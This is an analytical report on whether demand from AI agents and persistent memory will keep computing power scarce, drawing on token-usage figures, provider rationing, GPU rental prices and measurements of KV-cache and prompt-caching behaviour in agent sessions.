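# Will demand from AI agents and persistent memory keep computing power scarce?

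## What scarcity means and how running a model uses hardware

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that create and run AI models. Analysts count it in operations per second or in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Through 2026 the companies that sell access to AI models had less compute than they wanted. NBR's *AI hyperscalers’ architecture of scarcity* quotes Sundar Pichai, head of Google and its parent Alphabet, as saying in the spring, "We are compute constrained in the near term." In October he was still talking about adding capacity to keep up, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach any given level of ability kept falling. Whether the shortage lasts depends on how fast use grows. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, and persistent memory, which carries information from one session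 to the next, could make it grow very fast.

The question is hard because use, capacity and efficiency all grow by multiples each year, so modest differences between their growth rates decide the answer. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in May that worldwide use of tokens was growing about tenfold a year. Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio of use to capacity would roughly triple in one year and grow nearly ninefold in two. If smaller models and better software also cut the compute per token to a third each year, demand for compute would grow 3.3-fold a year and capacity would keep up. If they only halved it each year, demand would grow fivefold, and the ratio of demand to capacity would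 rise by almost half every year.

The growth rates are uncertain by more than that. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports that in October Pichai put the traffic through Google's interfaces for software developers at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, a little over four times the level of a year before. A November estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth over a year at 2.6-fold for compute capacity and 4.6-fold for the capacity to serve agents. If use grows fourfold, the shortage gets worse at the lower rate and eases at the higher one. Neither comparison is fair, since each matches one company's traffic with an estimate based on overall chip sales, but they show how little room for error there is.

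### Scarcity

In this report, computing power is scarce when buyers want more of it at current prices than sellers can supply. Sellers can respond by rationing supply at the current price or by raising the price until demand falls to match supply.

In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models used up their five-hour allowances in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that allowances would run down faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Google capped even Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not meet demand. Scarcity also makes buyers wait. Indian startups that can pay for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) wait three to four months for them, according to Rediff's *GPU Shortage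 Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026). A company can also ration computing power among its own divisions. *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that research at Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, gets computing capacity first, which can limit cloud sales.

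Rationing is harder to spot when providers do it by lowering quality. Some weeks before the complaints in March, the head of Anthropic's coding product said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Customers who get a smaller model or less thinking time for the same subscription are in effect paying more, but price lists don't show the increase.

The rental market for chips relied more on price increases to ration supply. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If a price rise clears the market, anyone willing to pay the new price can rent a chip, and a strict economist would no longer call it a shortage. The rise still counts as scarcity here because buyers wanted more than sellers had at the old price. Once the price settles at a high level, compute is expensive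 but no longer scarce in this sense, since nobody is waiting for it. The market had not settled in early 2026. SemiAnalysis found that chips for rent without a long contract were sold out despite the price increases.

Compute is also scarce in a looser sense, because almost anyone would take more of it if it were free. That would be true even if half the world's data centres stood idle, so it has no bearing on whether agents and memory keep capacity short. The two senses are easy to confuse because a flat subscription makes the next token free to the user, and such a plan needs some limit even when chips are plentiful. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI compute, told Scientific American that using AI ten times more heavily costs the provider roughly ten times more, which was never true of office software or email. A usage limit on a $20 plan is therefore weak evidence of scarcity,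 though a limit that tightens at peak hours is better evidence. Shrinking allowances are ambiguous too. The co-founder of Juspay, an Indian payments company, told reporters that allowances had already fallen to a fifth of their peak because providers need to make money on the plans.

Heim thinks sellers ration for now, rather than charge more, so that every customer gets some use of the product, and that they will raise prices in time. That change had begun by April, when, according to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, Anthropic started moving enterprise customers to a $20 fee per seat plus a charge for each token, and tied the move to the shortage of compute.

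Local conditions can also cause a shortage that has little to do with agents. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in the autumn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Export controls explain most of the difference.

### How a model runs

AI companies use compute for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce output. Both can run on the same kinds of chip, so a company short of capacity has to choose between them. Training goes on around the clock, while inference peaks when customers are awake.

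The input to a language model consists of the user's question and any accompanying instructions, documents and earlier conversation. The model's context is all the tokens it takes into account when it writes the next one. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the entire input at once. For every token, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to look up and draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The server stores these lists in the KV cache so that the model does not have to compute them again. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, adding each token's key and value to the cache and using the lengthened context to write the next token.

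The two stages put very different loads on the hardware. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory chips beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates the time for each stage as the longer of the arithmetic time and the data-transfer time, because the two can largely overlap. According to the hardware figures it lists, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can perform 720 quadrillion four-bit operations a second and move 576 trillion bytes a second from its memory chips. The rack can therefore do roughly 1,250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

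A weight stored in four bits occupies half a byte, and each token requires two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so each byte is used for four operations per token. When a model that uses all its weights for every token reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all 8,000, performing 32,000 operations per byte fetched. The arithmetic takes far longer than the fetching, so calculation limits this stage, called prefill. When the same model writes one token for one user, it performs only four operations per byte fetched. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time because moving data limits this stage, called decode.

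Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means decoding for many users together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. On these figures, a batch of about 300 would balance calculation and data movement. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, so they need bigger batches. Batching doesn't reduce the reading of the KV cache, because each user has a separate cache and the chip must read all of it for every token it generates for that user. This part of the work therefore stays limited by data movement at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Calculation usually limits prefill, but there are exceptions, such as very short prompts, which use each fetched weight in few calculations.

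The cache can be larger than the model. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama 2 needs 50 gigabytes for its cache and 14 for its weights, according to *PackKV* (2025). Other designs need much less. *PrefillOnly* (2025) gives a figure of around 12 gigabytes for the cache of Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger and newer model, with the same context. Epoch AI's numbers imply about 3.5 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters that stores its keys and values in compressed form. A longer context always means more data to store and move, but the increase varies at least tenfold between models.

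Nvidia's GPUs have improved more at arithmetic than at moving data from memory, which decode depends on. Ma and Patterson, two Google engineers, report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that arithmetic speed rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate of moving data from memory rose 17-fold. They add that the price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI chips rely on, rose about 35% from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper. Because arithmetic and memory speed improve at different rates, a count of the world's compute in operations per second can overstate its capacity for work that is mostly decode, or understate it when newer chips improve memory more than arithmetic. Tom's Hardware describes the export-compliant cards that Chinese companies have been buying as useful mostly for simpler work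 such as prefill. Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate servers. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a decode server needs to read the cache quickly and have enough room to keep long-lived caches nearby.

### Agents and persistent memory

An agent is a model run in a loop. It plans, calls a tool (such as a search engine or a program that runs code), reads the result and decides what to do next, often over dozens of steps. Each step is a new request whose input includes most of what came before. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context, it produces or gathers 40,000 tokens, but the inputs of the 20 requests add up to 420,000.

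Prompt caching removes much of that repetition. The server keeps the KV cache between requests, and when a new request opens with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server runs prefill only on the new tokens. This reduces calculation, but the cache still takes up room on the memory chips or in slower storage, and decode still has to read it for every token the agent writes. Agents therefore tend to have long inputs and use memory chips heavily. Epoch AI cites usage data in which the average request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, compared with about 25,000 tokens of input for a coding agent. According to *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026), Meta warned investors when it reported earnings in October 2026 that its new agentic app, Muse, was proving extremely computing intensive.

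Persistent memory is a product feature, distinct from memory chips and the KV cache. It stores facts about a user or a task when a session ends and brings them back in a later one. The usual method is to keep notes or past conversations as text, pick out what seems relevant and put it into the context, where it requires prefill computation and enlarges the KV cache like any other input. Ma and Patterson list this kind of retrieval from a user's own data among the trends that make inference harder to serve. It can also save compute if the model can use the notes instead of working something out again, so measurement is needed to tell which effect is larger.

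### Three factors

The demand for inference breaks down into three factors:

**compute demanded = tasks × tokens per task × compute per token**

Because the factors multiply, moderate growth in each produces a large increase in the compute needed. In Heim's example, if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to a hundred times the compute.

Different kinds of evidence cover different factors. The token totals that companies publish record usage, which is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task. Measurements of agents and memory features isolate the tokens per task. Engineering models calculate the compute per token for a particular model on particular chips, and from that how many tokens the world's hardware could serve. Efficiency studies measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. This covers both tokens per task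 and compute per token, since an improved model may finish the job in fewer tokens or may be smaller. Training lies outside the formula, and company accounts are the main source on how much capacity it takes. Rental prices and queues show whether total demand, including training, exceeds supply.

The formula's factors are not independent. When tokens get cheaper, people tend to hand over more tasks, which economists call the rebound effect. Usage records understate demand when companies ration, because they count only the tokens served. A slowdown in the totals may therefore reflect full data centres as easily as weaker demand.

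Token totals also combine tokens that need different amounts of computation. Prefill processes thousands of input tokens together, whereas each output token needs its own decode step. Cached input tokens skip most of the calculation. In May, Epoch AI estimated that Google was generating about 130 million output tokens a second. It started from Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, which very likely includes input, and assumed eight input tokens for each output token. The estimate depends directly on that assumed ratio.

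The size of the model matters as much. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this buys about 5 million output tokens, plus the accompanying input, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Part of this fivefold price difference is profit margin, so it is only a rough guide to the difference in compute per token. Demand for compute is rising much more slowly than token totals if most of the growth comes from small models writing search summaries, but it may be rising faster than the totals if most comes from long coding sessions on the largest models.

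## Usage records: how fast demand for tokens has grown

Google publishes the largest token count. At its developer conference in May 2026, it said it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Chrome Unboxed reported more than 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025, over 20 times the level a year earlier. VectorShift puts the July 2025 figure at 980 trillion.

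Growth then slowed considerably. The total rose about 2.5-fold in the seven months from October to May, equivalent to a little under fivefold a year. AllMind AI's *Google's latest AI numbers are huge* compares the 3.2 quadrillion with an undated earlier figure of 480 trillion, which must predate July 2025 and probably comes from the previous year's conference. If so, Google's total doubled in about two months and then grew 3.3-fold over the next ten. Search may explain the early burst, since adding AI summaries to a search engine that billions of people already use produces a very large, one-time jump in requests.

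Google's other series excludes Search and counts the tokens that pass through the company's API (application programming interface), which customers' own software uses to send requests to a model. Google (2025) put this traffic at 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists the later quarterly figures as just over 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and, in October 2026, nearly 32 billion. That is 4.6-fold growth in a year. Quarterly growth was between 38% and 60%, with no clear trend.

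OpenAI's API traffic rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The Stack traces the March figure to OpenAI's announcement of a funding round. OpenAI's traffic thus grew 2.5-fold in five or six months, which would be six- to ninefold over a full year, depending on when in October the count starts. Google's API traffic rose 2.3-fold over roughly the same half-year, from almost the same starting point. Since both companies grew at about the same pace, neither can have grown mainly by taking customers from the other.

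The longest detailed record comes from OpenRouter, a company that routes users' requests to more than 400 models from competing providers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 11.4 billion tokens at the start of January 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026, an almost 1,400-fold increase, or about 23-fold a year. This rate is a poor guide to the rest of the market because OpenRouter is a young company that started from next to nothing, and its growth includes new customers as well as heavier use by existing ones.

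Converted to trillions of tokens a month, the series compare as follows:

| Series | Period | Trillions of tokens a month | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | July 2025 to May 2026 | 980 → 3,200 | about 4-fold |
| Google, API only | October 2025 to October 2026 | 307 → 1,400 | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 to March 2026 | 263 → 657 | 6- to 9-fold |
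| OpenRouter | January 2024 to April 2026 | 0.05 → 68 | about 23-fold |
| World, Exponential View | quoted in May 2026 | about 13,300 | about 10-fold |
| World, Borri and colleagues | May 2026 | 5,000 to 7,000 | not given |

The tenfold yearly growth in token use that Epoch AI compared with chip capacity in May now looks high. It was based on Google's total and a world estimate by the newsletter Exponential View, but Google's own figures show at most 6.7-fold growth in the year to May 2026. The only series that runs into the autumn shows 4.6-fold growth. If use grew at that rate everywhere while capacity grew 3.4-fold, the ratio of use to capacity would rise by about a third each year.

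Any acceleration caused by agents should also appear early in API traffic, because software that runs agents mostly reaches models through APIs. Google's quarterly figures show no such acceleration. But they might not show one even if demand had accelerated, because Google was already capping Meta's use and could not have served the extra demand.

### The world total

Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. Epoch AI quotes this estimate without showing how it was calculated. Borri and colleagues estimate the total for May 2026 at 5 to 7 quadrillion. They start from Google's 3.2 quadrillion, allow for the other major providers, and note that the result agrees with Goldman Sachs projections.

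Timing cannot explain the gap. Epoch AI quoted the figure of 40 quadrillion tokens on 25 May, so the latest full quarter it could cover ended in March. If use was growing tenfold a year, the same method would have given well over 20 quadrillion for May alone, more than three times what Borri and colleagues estimate.

The published figures fit the lower estimate more easily. Google's total and OpenAI's API traffic come to about 3.9 quadrillion tokens a month. Borri and colleagues' estimate leaves 1 to 3 quadrillion for all other use, including ChatGPT, Anthropic and the Chinese companies. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in March. At OpenRouter's average request size, each would have had to send about five requests a day to use 1 quadrillion tokens a month, which is possible but a lot for people who may open the app only once or twice a week.

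Exponential View's estimate leaves more than 9 quadrillion tokens for the same group, nearly three times Google's total. Chinese platforms are an obvious possible source of the difference. Borri and colleagues do not list the providers they added to Google, so their figure may omit much of the use in China and of models that companies run on their own machines.

The choice of estimate affects some commonly quoted shares. OpenRouter handled about 100 trillion tokens a month in May. That is 1.4% to 2% of the world total on the lower estimate, the source of the usual 2% figure, and under 1% on the higher one. Google's share is about half on the lower estimate and about a quarter on the higher one. The disagreement matters less for growth. A twofold error in the level equals four to six months of growth at the rates above, and if the error stays twofold, it does not affect the growth rate.

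### Heavier use and the rise of agents

Token use can grow because more people use AI or because each person uses more of it. Google's Gemini app went from 450 million to 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, while the number of queries tripled, so queries per user roughly doubled in three months. Between July and October 2026, the app's users grew only about 5%, to more than a billion, while Google's API traffic, which comes from different customers, rose 40%. An app with a billion users cannot keep adding them at the old pace, so fast growth in token use from here on has to come mostly from heavier use.

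Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, an average of about 700 million each. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily, around 14 million people, used it as heavily as the staff of Meta or Apple, they would need between 10 trillion and 350 trillion output tokens a day. The bottom of that range is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Google's entire output. The top is much less believable, because it assumes every engineer spends the full $300 a day that some Apple engineers may spend, and spends it on a fairly cheap model.

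Borri and colleagues licensed OpenRouter's data to study whether growth in AI use predicts stock returns. The data cover 380.8 trillion tokens and millions of anonymous accounts. They can also be used to examine heavy use more closely, because they give the number of requests, the input and output tokens and the dollars spent for each account, model and day. Company totals lack this detail and cover only one provider each, whereas 70% of OpenRouter's accounts use at least two.

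A small group of accounts uses most of the tokens. On the median day of use, an account sends 16 requests and uses about 79,000 tokens, while the mean is 110 requests and 1.2 million tokens. Half of all accounts were active on three days or fewer. Heavy use has also grown faster than light use. Borri and colleagues classed a record as heavy if its input tokens would have ranked in roughly the top quarter of records from the preceding 13 weeks, and as light otherwise. Tokens in the heavy group grew about 7% a week on average and those in the light group about 5%, which compounds over a year to about 36-fold and 16-fold growth.

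Much of the heavy use comes from agents. Borri and colleagues classify a request as agentic if it ended with the model calling an external tool, and they count all its input and output tokens towards the agentic share of tokens. This share was close to zero in 2024, rose sharply through 2025 and reached 52.2% in the last full week of the data.

The definition is easy to apply to billions of requests, but it includes some that it shouldn't and misses others. A chatbot that looks up the temperature in Rome counts as an agent. The last step of a long coding job doesn't count if the model only reports what it did and calls no tools. The definition also misses agents whose software extracts commands from ordinary text instead of using the formal tool-calling feature. Part of the rise from zero may therefore come from developers adopting that feature for agents they were already running.

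Even on OpenRouter, agents account for only about half of the growth since early 2024. If they made up 52% of tokens in the final week, other uses still came to about 7.5 trillion, some 650 times the platform's entire volume in the first week of 2024. Agents must account for more than half of recent growth, since they started late and were still growing faster than other uses when the data end.

Cache reads, the input tokens that providers serve through prompt caching, grew along with the use of agents, from almost nothing in 2024 to between 40% and 50% of all tokens in April 2026. Reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working out an answer, rose much more slowly.

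Cache reads inflate the growth rate. If their share of the total rose from zero to 40–50%, the number of tokens that chips had to process afresh grew about 700- to 800-fold instead of 1,400-fold, and the yearly rate was 17- to 18-fold instead of about 23-fold. This correction is probably too large for compute as a whole, because cached tokens still add to the load on memory chips.

The agentic share of spending rose more slowly than the agentic share of tokens, because the average price of an agentic token fell. Borri and colleagues say it fell because providers charge less for cached input and because more of the agentic requests went to cheaper models as companies struggled with fast-growing token bills. If agents used half of all tokens, at half the price per token of other uses, they would account for a third of spending. Since prices loosely follow computing costs, agents on OpenRouter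 probably used a smaller share of the compute than of the tokens.

The 52% is not a reliable estimate for the world. In *State of AI*, an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) describe the platform as representative of global use, but several of them work for OpenRouter. Borri and colleagues think it probably has too many developers and sophisticated users. The topics support their view, since programming made up 37% of the tokens that OpenRouter had sorted by topic at the end of their data, and technology another 26%. The topic labels are also imperfect because, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, an automatic classifier uses only up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who agreed to this in return for a discount.

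Google's traffic has a very different make-up. The API carried roughly a quarter of the company's tokens in both October 2025 and May 2026, assuming that Google's total includes API traffic. If agents generated half of the API traffic and none of Google's other traffic, they would have used about an eighth of its tokens. The true share may be higher, since Pichai says that people now give the Gemini app multi-step tasks, and Google plans to bring agents to Search next. Coding agents on Anthropic or OpenAI subscriptions also bypass OpenRouter, and they would raise agents' share of tokens worldwide by an unknown amount.

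### What token counts leave out

The mix of large and small models that process these tokens keeps changing. By late 2025, about a third of OpenRouter's tokens went to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which tend to be cheaper. In October 2026, Google limited free users to Flash-Lite, the lightest of its three Gemini models, according to Rijo. If those users keep sending the same questions, Google's token count will hardly change but the compute it uses for them will fall. If paying customers moved to larger models, compute would rise with little change in tokens. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

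The amount of text or work a token represents also varies. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. When a company replaces a model with one that reasons at greater length, its token total rises even if customers' requests stay the same.

Much of the use is free, and some of it is unrequested. Google, for example, may show an AI summary whether or not the user wants one. These summaries take up computing capacity, but they are weak evidence of economic demand because users pay nothing for them and Google could shorten them or show fewer if it needed the chips for something else. API traffic and OpenRouter's records are better evidence because they consist mainly of paid requests.

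Paying customers can waste tokens too. If an employer sets a target for AI use, an employee might leave an agent running just to meet it. A total such as Meta's 60 trillion does not distinguish those tokens from ones used to finish a project. Even if all of Meta's tokens were wasted, they would be only about 1% of the world's monthly use as Borri and colleagues estimate it, but many companies could be wasting tokens in the same way. Wasted tokens still occupy chips, but a company would cut them first if its token bill became a problem, so growth that depends on them could reverse quickly.

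Prices fell while token counts rose. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's launch price, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. Some of the growth is therefore a response to lower prices, and would stop if scarcity kept prices from falling. Economists cannot tell how much from the totals alone, so they estimate price elasticities from the same OpenRouter data.

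All these problems can make demand look stronger than it is, while rationing can make it look weaker. Anthropic's peak-hour limits, introduced in March 2026, applied from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. OpenAI dropped its video app Sora partly to free capacity for coding and business products, so the tokens that Sora's users would have generated don't appear in any series. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over things the company was not pursuing for lack of compute.

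Outages are easier to measure. Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to Hindustan Times, so it was down for about 23 hours. That is very poor for business software, but it removed only about 1% of the tokens, and other companies processed some of those instead. The software company Retool, for example, moved its agent from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because of the outages. The demand lost to usage limits and abandoned products could be much larger than 1%, but none of the companies has published a count of the requests it turned away.

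## Measurements of agents and memory features: how much compute one task takes

Recordings of individual sessions show how much more work an agent does than a chat, which token totals cannot. In these recordings, agents read hundreds or thousands of times as many tokens as a short chat, although prompt caching avoids most of the computation. There is much less evidence on persistent memory, and estimates of the compute it uses come mostly from arithmetic.

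### How an agent's tokens add up

A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the software that runs an agent must resend the whole context at every step. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) divides the input to each call into the opening instructions, the history and the newest message or tool result. The opening instructions include a description of every tool the agent may use. The history contains everything the model has received and written since then, such as files, web pages, test results and its own reasoning.

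Suppose an agent has an opening of 10,000 tokens and makes 50 calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The first call has 10,000 tokens of input, the second 11,000 and the fiftieth 59,000. For *n* calls, an opening of *S* tokens and growth of *g* tokens per call, the total is:

**input tokens = n × S + g × n(n − 1) / 2**

Here the opening accounts for 500,000 tokens and the history for 1,225,000, for a total of 1,725,000. The history term grows with the square of the number of calls, so 100 calls would need 5.95 million tokens, almost 3.5 times as many as 50 calls. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this growth exponential in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it quadratic in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, which is correct if each step adds about the same amount.

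Very few of these tokens are new. With perfect prompt caching, the server runs prefill once on the opening and once on each later addition, for a total of 59,000 tokens, about 29 times fewer. This total leaves out what the last call adds, because no later call reads it. The server could run prefill on slightly fewer tokens by also keeping the cache entries it creates while the model writes. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, found signs that Claude models and GPT-5.5 are mostly served without keeping those entries, so the text a model has just written goes through prefill at the next step.

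Caching reduces the price of input by less than it reduces the computation. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, so the input in the example costs as much as about 226,000 fresh tokens, which is between a seventh and an eighth of its price without caching.

Running more tools in each call also reduces input tokens. If the agent ran two tools per call and added 2,000 tokens each time, it could gather the same material with 25 calls and 850,000 input tokens, half the original total. Most agents make little use of this. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded made an average of 1.2 tool calls per step.

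An agent can also start subagents, which begin with a fresh context and report back. If the agent in the example hands 20 of its calls to a subagent and receives a 1,000-token report, the two together read about 1.17 million tokens. This is a third fewer than the agent read alone, because neither history grows as long. New tokens rise from 59,000 to 69,000, since the subagent needs its own opening. But the saving assumes the subagent does only work the main agent would have done anyway. If the ease of using subagents leads the agent to search in four places instead of one, total use goes up.

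### Tokens per task in real sessions

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of agents at work. It covers a sample of June 2026 traffic from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, with 3.2 million users and 95 trillion tokens. Zhu and colleagues published logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, in their daily work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) records how staff at the research firm SemiAnalysis used such agents, spending more than $3 million on tokens. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) gives comparable figures for WildChat, a collection of real chats, and for agents working on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs.

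Dividing the totals gives these averages:

| Record | Use | Calls per session | Tokens per call | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Chat | 2.3 | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| SWE-bench | Coding agent, test problems | 47 | 22,000 | 1 million |
| GitHub Copilot | Coding agent, daily work | 59 | 125,000 | 7.3 million |
| TraceLab | Coding agent, daily work | 84 | 154,000 | 12.9 million |
| AgentX | Mostly coding, heavy users | 410 | 179,000 | 73 million |

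Agents carry much more context in daily work than in the test problems, because each test run starts afresh and ends after one problem. In the three records of daily work, input tokens per call are five to seven times the 25,000 that Epoch AI cited for coding agents in May, a difference that affects any estimate of how many agents the world's chips can serve. The Copilot average is the safest of the three to generalise from, because the TraceLab developers are mostly from the researchers' own circle and SemiAnalysis describes most of its team as AI power users.

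A session can cover several tasks. In TraceLab, a developer makes about nine requests per session, and each request leads to about nine calls. One request therefore uses around 1.4 million tokens on average, not far from the million in a SWE-bench run. The typical request is much smaller. At list prices, the median request costs $0.33, while the mean is $1.01. The median session costs $0.61 and the mean is $9.70. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost at least $178 each, so they must account for at least 18% of all spending.

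Token use varies just as widely outside coding. Ding and colleagues ran 820 small jobs in early 2025, such as finding a pizza shop on a map or summarising a news article from the web. The average job took 49,000 tokens with one model and 877,000 with another. Simple jobs took nearly the same number of tokens every time, while jobs that involved web browsing varied a lot.

How much more compute an agent uses than a chat depends on the chat product. Bai and colleagues report that agentic coding uses 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, but the chats they compared date from 2023, and chat products have since added tools and long instructions. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers four Microsoft 365 products, three of them agents. Deep Research, an agent that searches company documents, makes about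 25 model calls per session, while Enterprise Chat makes about 6. The median Deep Research session also has roughly two and a half times the peak context. Multiplying the two ratios gives about ten times as many tokens per session. This estimate is rough because it mixes means with medians, but it suggests that moving today's office workers from chat to agents would raise token use by far less than a thousandfold.

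An agent can also use very different numbers of tokens on the same task from one run to the next. Bai and colleagues gave 500 SWE-bench problems to eight models and ran each problem four times. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a problem used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. Success rates rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off. The runs that used more tokens contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

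Experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use. About 7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they rated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use were also poor. They were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39.

For a provider with millions of customers, random variation between runs mostly averages out, but differences between models and between agent programs do not. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models' relative use stayed much the same on the 230 problems that every model solved. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a 2.5-fold difference in the cost of a finished software feature between agent programs running the same model. A new default model or a software update can therefore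 double or halve the tokens per task even when users ask for the same work.

### What caching leaves for the chips to do

Caching removes repeated prefill, but decode still has to read the whole cache for every token written. The amount read can be roughly estimated from Llama 2 70B, an open model whose cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token. Arya and colleagues used its cache layout as a stand-in because they could not disclose the design of Microsoft's models.

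Suppose the agent in the 50-call example writes 300 of the 1,000 tokens that each call adds and receives the other 700 from tools. It writes 15,000 tokens in total, with an average context of about 34,500 tokens. A single GB200 chip would read 11 gigabytes of cache for each token written, or 170 terabytes over the whole task. The chip moves 8 terabytes a second, so this would take 21 seconds.

At its peak speed, the same chip would take about 24 seconds for prefill without caching, counting only the multiplications by the model's weights. Perfect caching reduces the number of tokens processed 29-fold and cuts prefill to less than one second. It doesn't shorten the time spent reading the cache, however, so the total for both only falls from 45 seconds to 22. If the cache were as compact as that of Kimi K2.6, which needs about a ninth of the space, perfect caching would cut the total more than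 eightfold. Both results leave out the time to fetch the weights during decode, which many users share.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran agents on five tests and found that, once caching works well, decode takes up most of the running time. In TraceLab, the median step reads 119,000 cached tokens, adds 875 new ones and writes 214. Even with their discount, cached tokens make up 59.5% of the cost at list prices, while output makes up only 11.2%. Codex's output also slowed as its context grew, from about 74 tokens a second with 12,000 input tokens to 55 with 185,000, although other causes may have contributed.

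Real servers fall short of perfect caching, some by much more than others. In Chang and colleagues' tests of ten agent programs, up to 99% of Claude Code's input came from the cache, but an open-source research agent reused 1% or less because it kept rearranging its context and fetching new material. The TraceLab agents reused 95.7% of their input, Microsoft's Deep Research 80% and Enterprise Chat 27%. The two research agents do similar jobs but have very different reuse rates, so the way the software assembles the context probably matters more than the type of task.

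The serving software can also waste a cache. Quilici and colleagues report that an engine from the chipmaker AMD reused only 5.6% of the input in their recorded sessions. It found most of the matching text but had already discarded a small part of the cache that it needed to continue. A fix raised reuse to 96.45% on the same sessions. Reuse also depends on which servers handle a call. In Deep Research, calls reused 88.9% of their context on average when they stayed on the same group of servers, but 29% when they moved to another group in the same region with the same model.

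Pauses are the other main cause of lost caches. In TraceLab, cache misses start when a session has been idle for five minutes, and after an hour almost every step misses. When a developer comes back from lunch, the server has to process the whole context again. As a result, the server had already processed about 81% of the tokens that went through prefill. Keeping every cache would have cut prefill by a further factor of five.

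Keeping caches longer takes more memory. Zhu and colleagues calculated that keeping every cache for an hour instead of a minute would raise reuse from 85.4% to 98.6%. But the caches of paused sessions would then need five times as much memory as those of sessions where the model is writing, up from three-quarters as much at one minute. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code users, also found that long sessions compete for the memory beside the processor.

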